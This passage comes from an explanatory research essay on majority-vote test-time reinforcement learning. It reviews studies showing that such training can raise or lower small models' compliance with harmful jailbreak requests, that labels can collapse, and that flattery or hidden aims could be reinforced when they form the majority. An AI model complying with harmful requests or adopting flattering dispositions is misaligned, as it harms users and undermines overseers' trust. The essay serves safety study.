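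Khattar and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how the program extracts answers. It was written for mathematics and takes the last token of each response as the label. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, so they share a label. Harmful responses end in many different ways, so their votes split. Suppose 26% of the responses to a request are refusals with the same last word, while the other 74% comply and end in dozens of different words. Refusal wins the plurality vote, and the training rewards it. Vote splitting favors safety here, the reverse of the charger example.

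The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why the same splitting didn't help the model that started at 82%. Khattar and colleagues also tried a different extraction rule, which gave every response without a number the same empty label. Refusals and most harmful responses should then have counted as the same answer, so the vote should not have favored refusal much. Yet harmful compliance fell even more in some preliminary runs, though not consistently across models and sources. Harmful responses with numbered steps might have received other labels, but nobody seems to have checked this.

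One control supports the idea that votes on the harmful requests cause the change. When Khattar and colleagues gave a reward only if the winning label was a number, the training no longer made Qwen-0.5B refuse more often. Training on mathematics alone also left harmful compliance almost unchanged in most cases, although for Llama-3B on WildJailbreak it fell from 35% to 5%.

Qwen-1.5B's mathematics score rose from 24.0% to 37.7% when it trained on mathematics problems alone, but only to between 32.3% and 36.0% when the training also included harmful requests. Some models began to reuse stock phrases. Llama-1B, for example, often wrote that a problem was a classic and the answer was 0. A model in that state might stop giving harmful instructions because it has stopped giving useful responses at all. That can't fully explain the fall from 74% to 0%, since Qwen-0.5B still solved 13.3% of the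 mathematics problems afterwards, compared with 14.8% without the harmful requests.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a rule about each prompt's dominant behavior. Khattar and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with 50 harmless instructions and retested the models on JailbreakV-28k.

| Model | Harmful compliance before | After training with harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|
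| Qwen-0.5B | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% | 25% |
| Llama-1B | 9% | 22% |
| Llama-3B | 4% | 20% |
| Llama-8B | 1% | 3% |

Compliance with these harmful requests was the minority behavior in all five models, and it grew in each. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened instruction-following in general, including on requests the models should refuse. Under the persona selection model, this would be a shift toward a more obedient Assistant. On either account, training can spread a disposition from prompts where it wins the vote to prompts where it used to lose. Voting without training can't do this because it treats each prompt separately.

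### When the majority label is wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong training labels. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a wrong answer may win the vote by chance in the sampling. Taking more samples reduces only the second kind of error, and only information from outside the model can reveal the first.

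When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on majority labels for the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, almost all the labels were wrong from the beginning. As training went on, the samples agreed more and more, until nearly all of them gave the same answer to each problem, and accuracy fell to zero. The rising agreement would have looked like steady progress to anyone who did not also measure accuracy.

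The outcome on those 30 problems depended strongly on how good the model was to begin with.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after training on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.8% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 8.0% | 15.2% |

Starting accuracy doesn't perfectly predict whether this training will help. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, the same training lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. Wang and colleagues developed a method that learns more cautiously from prompts with a narrow majority. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but on the 2025 AIME it collapsed with the same two models as the original method. This is expected, because the method addresses sampling error and not cases where the model's most common answer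 is wrong.

He et al. report that training on a small dataset can avoid collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences are wrong, but the AIME result shows that a small dataset doesn't always prevent it. The two findings may differ because of the models or the length of training, which was 240 passes through the problems in the AIME experiment.

Wrong labels sometimes do little damage, partly because of what *TRUER* (2026) calls a "lucky hit". Suppose the most common answer to a problem is wrong and has 16% of the samples, the right answer has 4%, and the remaining 80% are scattered over other wrong answers. The label is wrong, but the scattered answers correctly receive no reward, so 80% of the rewards are right. This requires at least three possible answers, because if the model can only comply or refuse, a wrong majority label makes every reward wrong. Training on the majority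 answer could therefore be riskier for conduct than its results in mathematics suggest, at least where the usual behavior is bad.

Narrow majorities are also dangerous because the labels with the weakest support have the strongest effect per matching sample. The usual training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction f of the samples match the label, each of them pushes the model with a strength of √((1 − f)/f), which is 0.33 when 90% agree and 3 when 10% agree. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards an answer only if it has a large share of the samples and a clear lead. Otherwise, the model learns only which answers to avoid. This helps against scattered errors, but it would not help against a disposition like flattery in the three-persona example, which has 95% of the samples and would pass any test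 of agreement.

A more promising remedy is to weight the votes by outside evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second model translate each sampled solution into a short program and run it. A solution whose answer matched the program's result counted as five votes instead of one. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 7.7% before training, 15.8% after training on plain majority votes and 20.8% after training on the weighted ones. The checks helped even though the verifier judged only about 73% of the solutions correctly.

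The difference was larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on plain majority votes lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while having a logic solver check the solutions raised it to 78.5%. A solver can check a puzzle because the rules fix the answer. A human or another model would have to check for flattery or a hidden aim, and a model trained on similar data might share the disposition.
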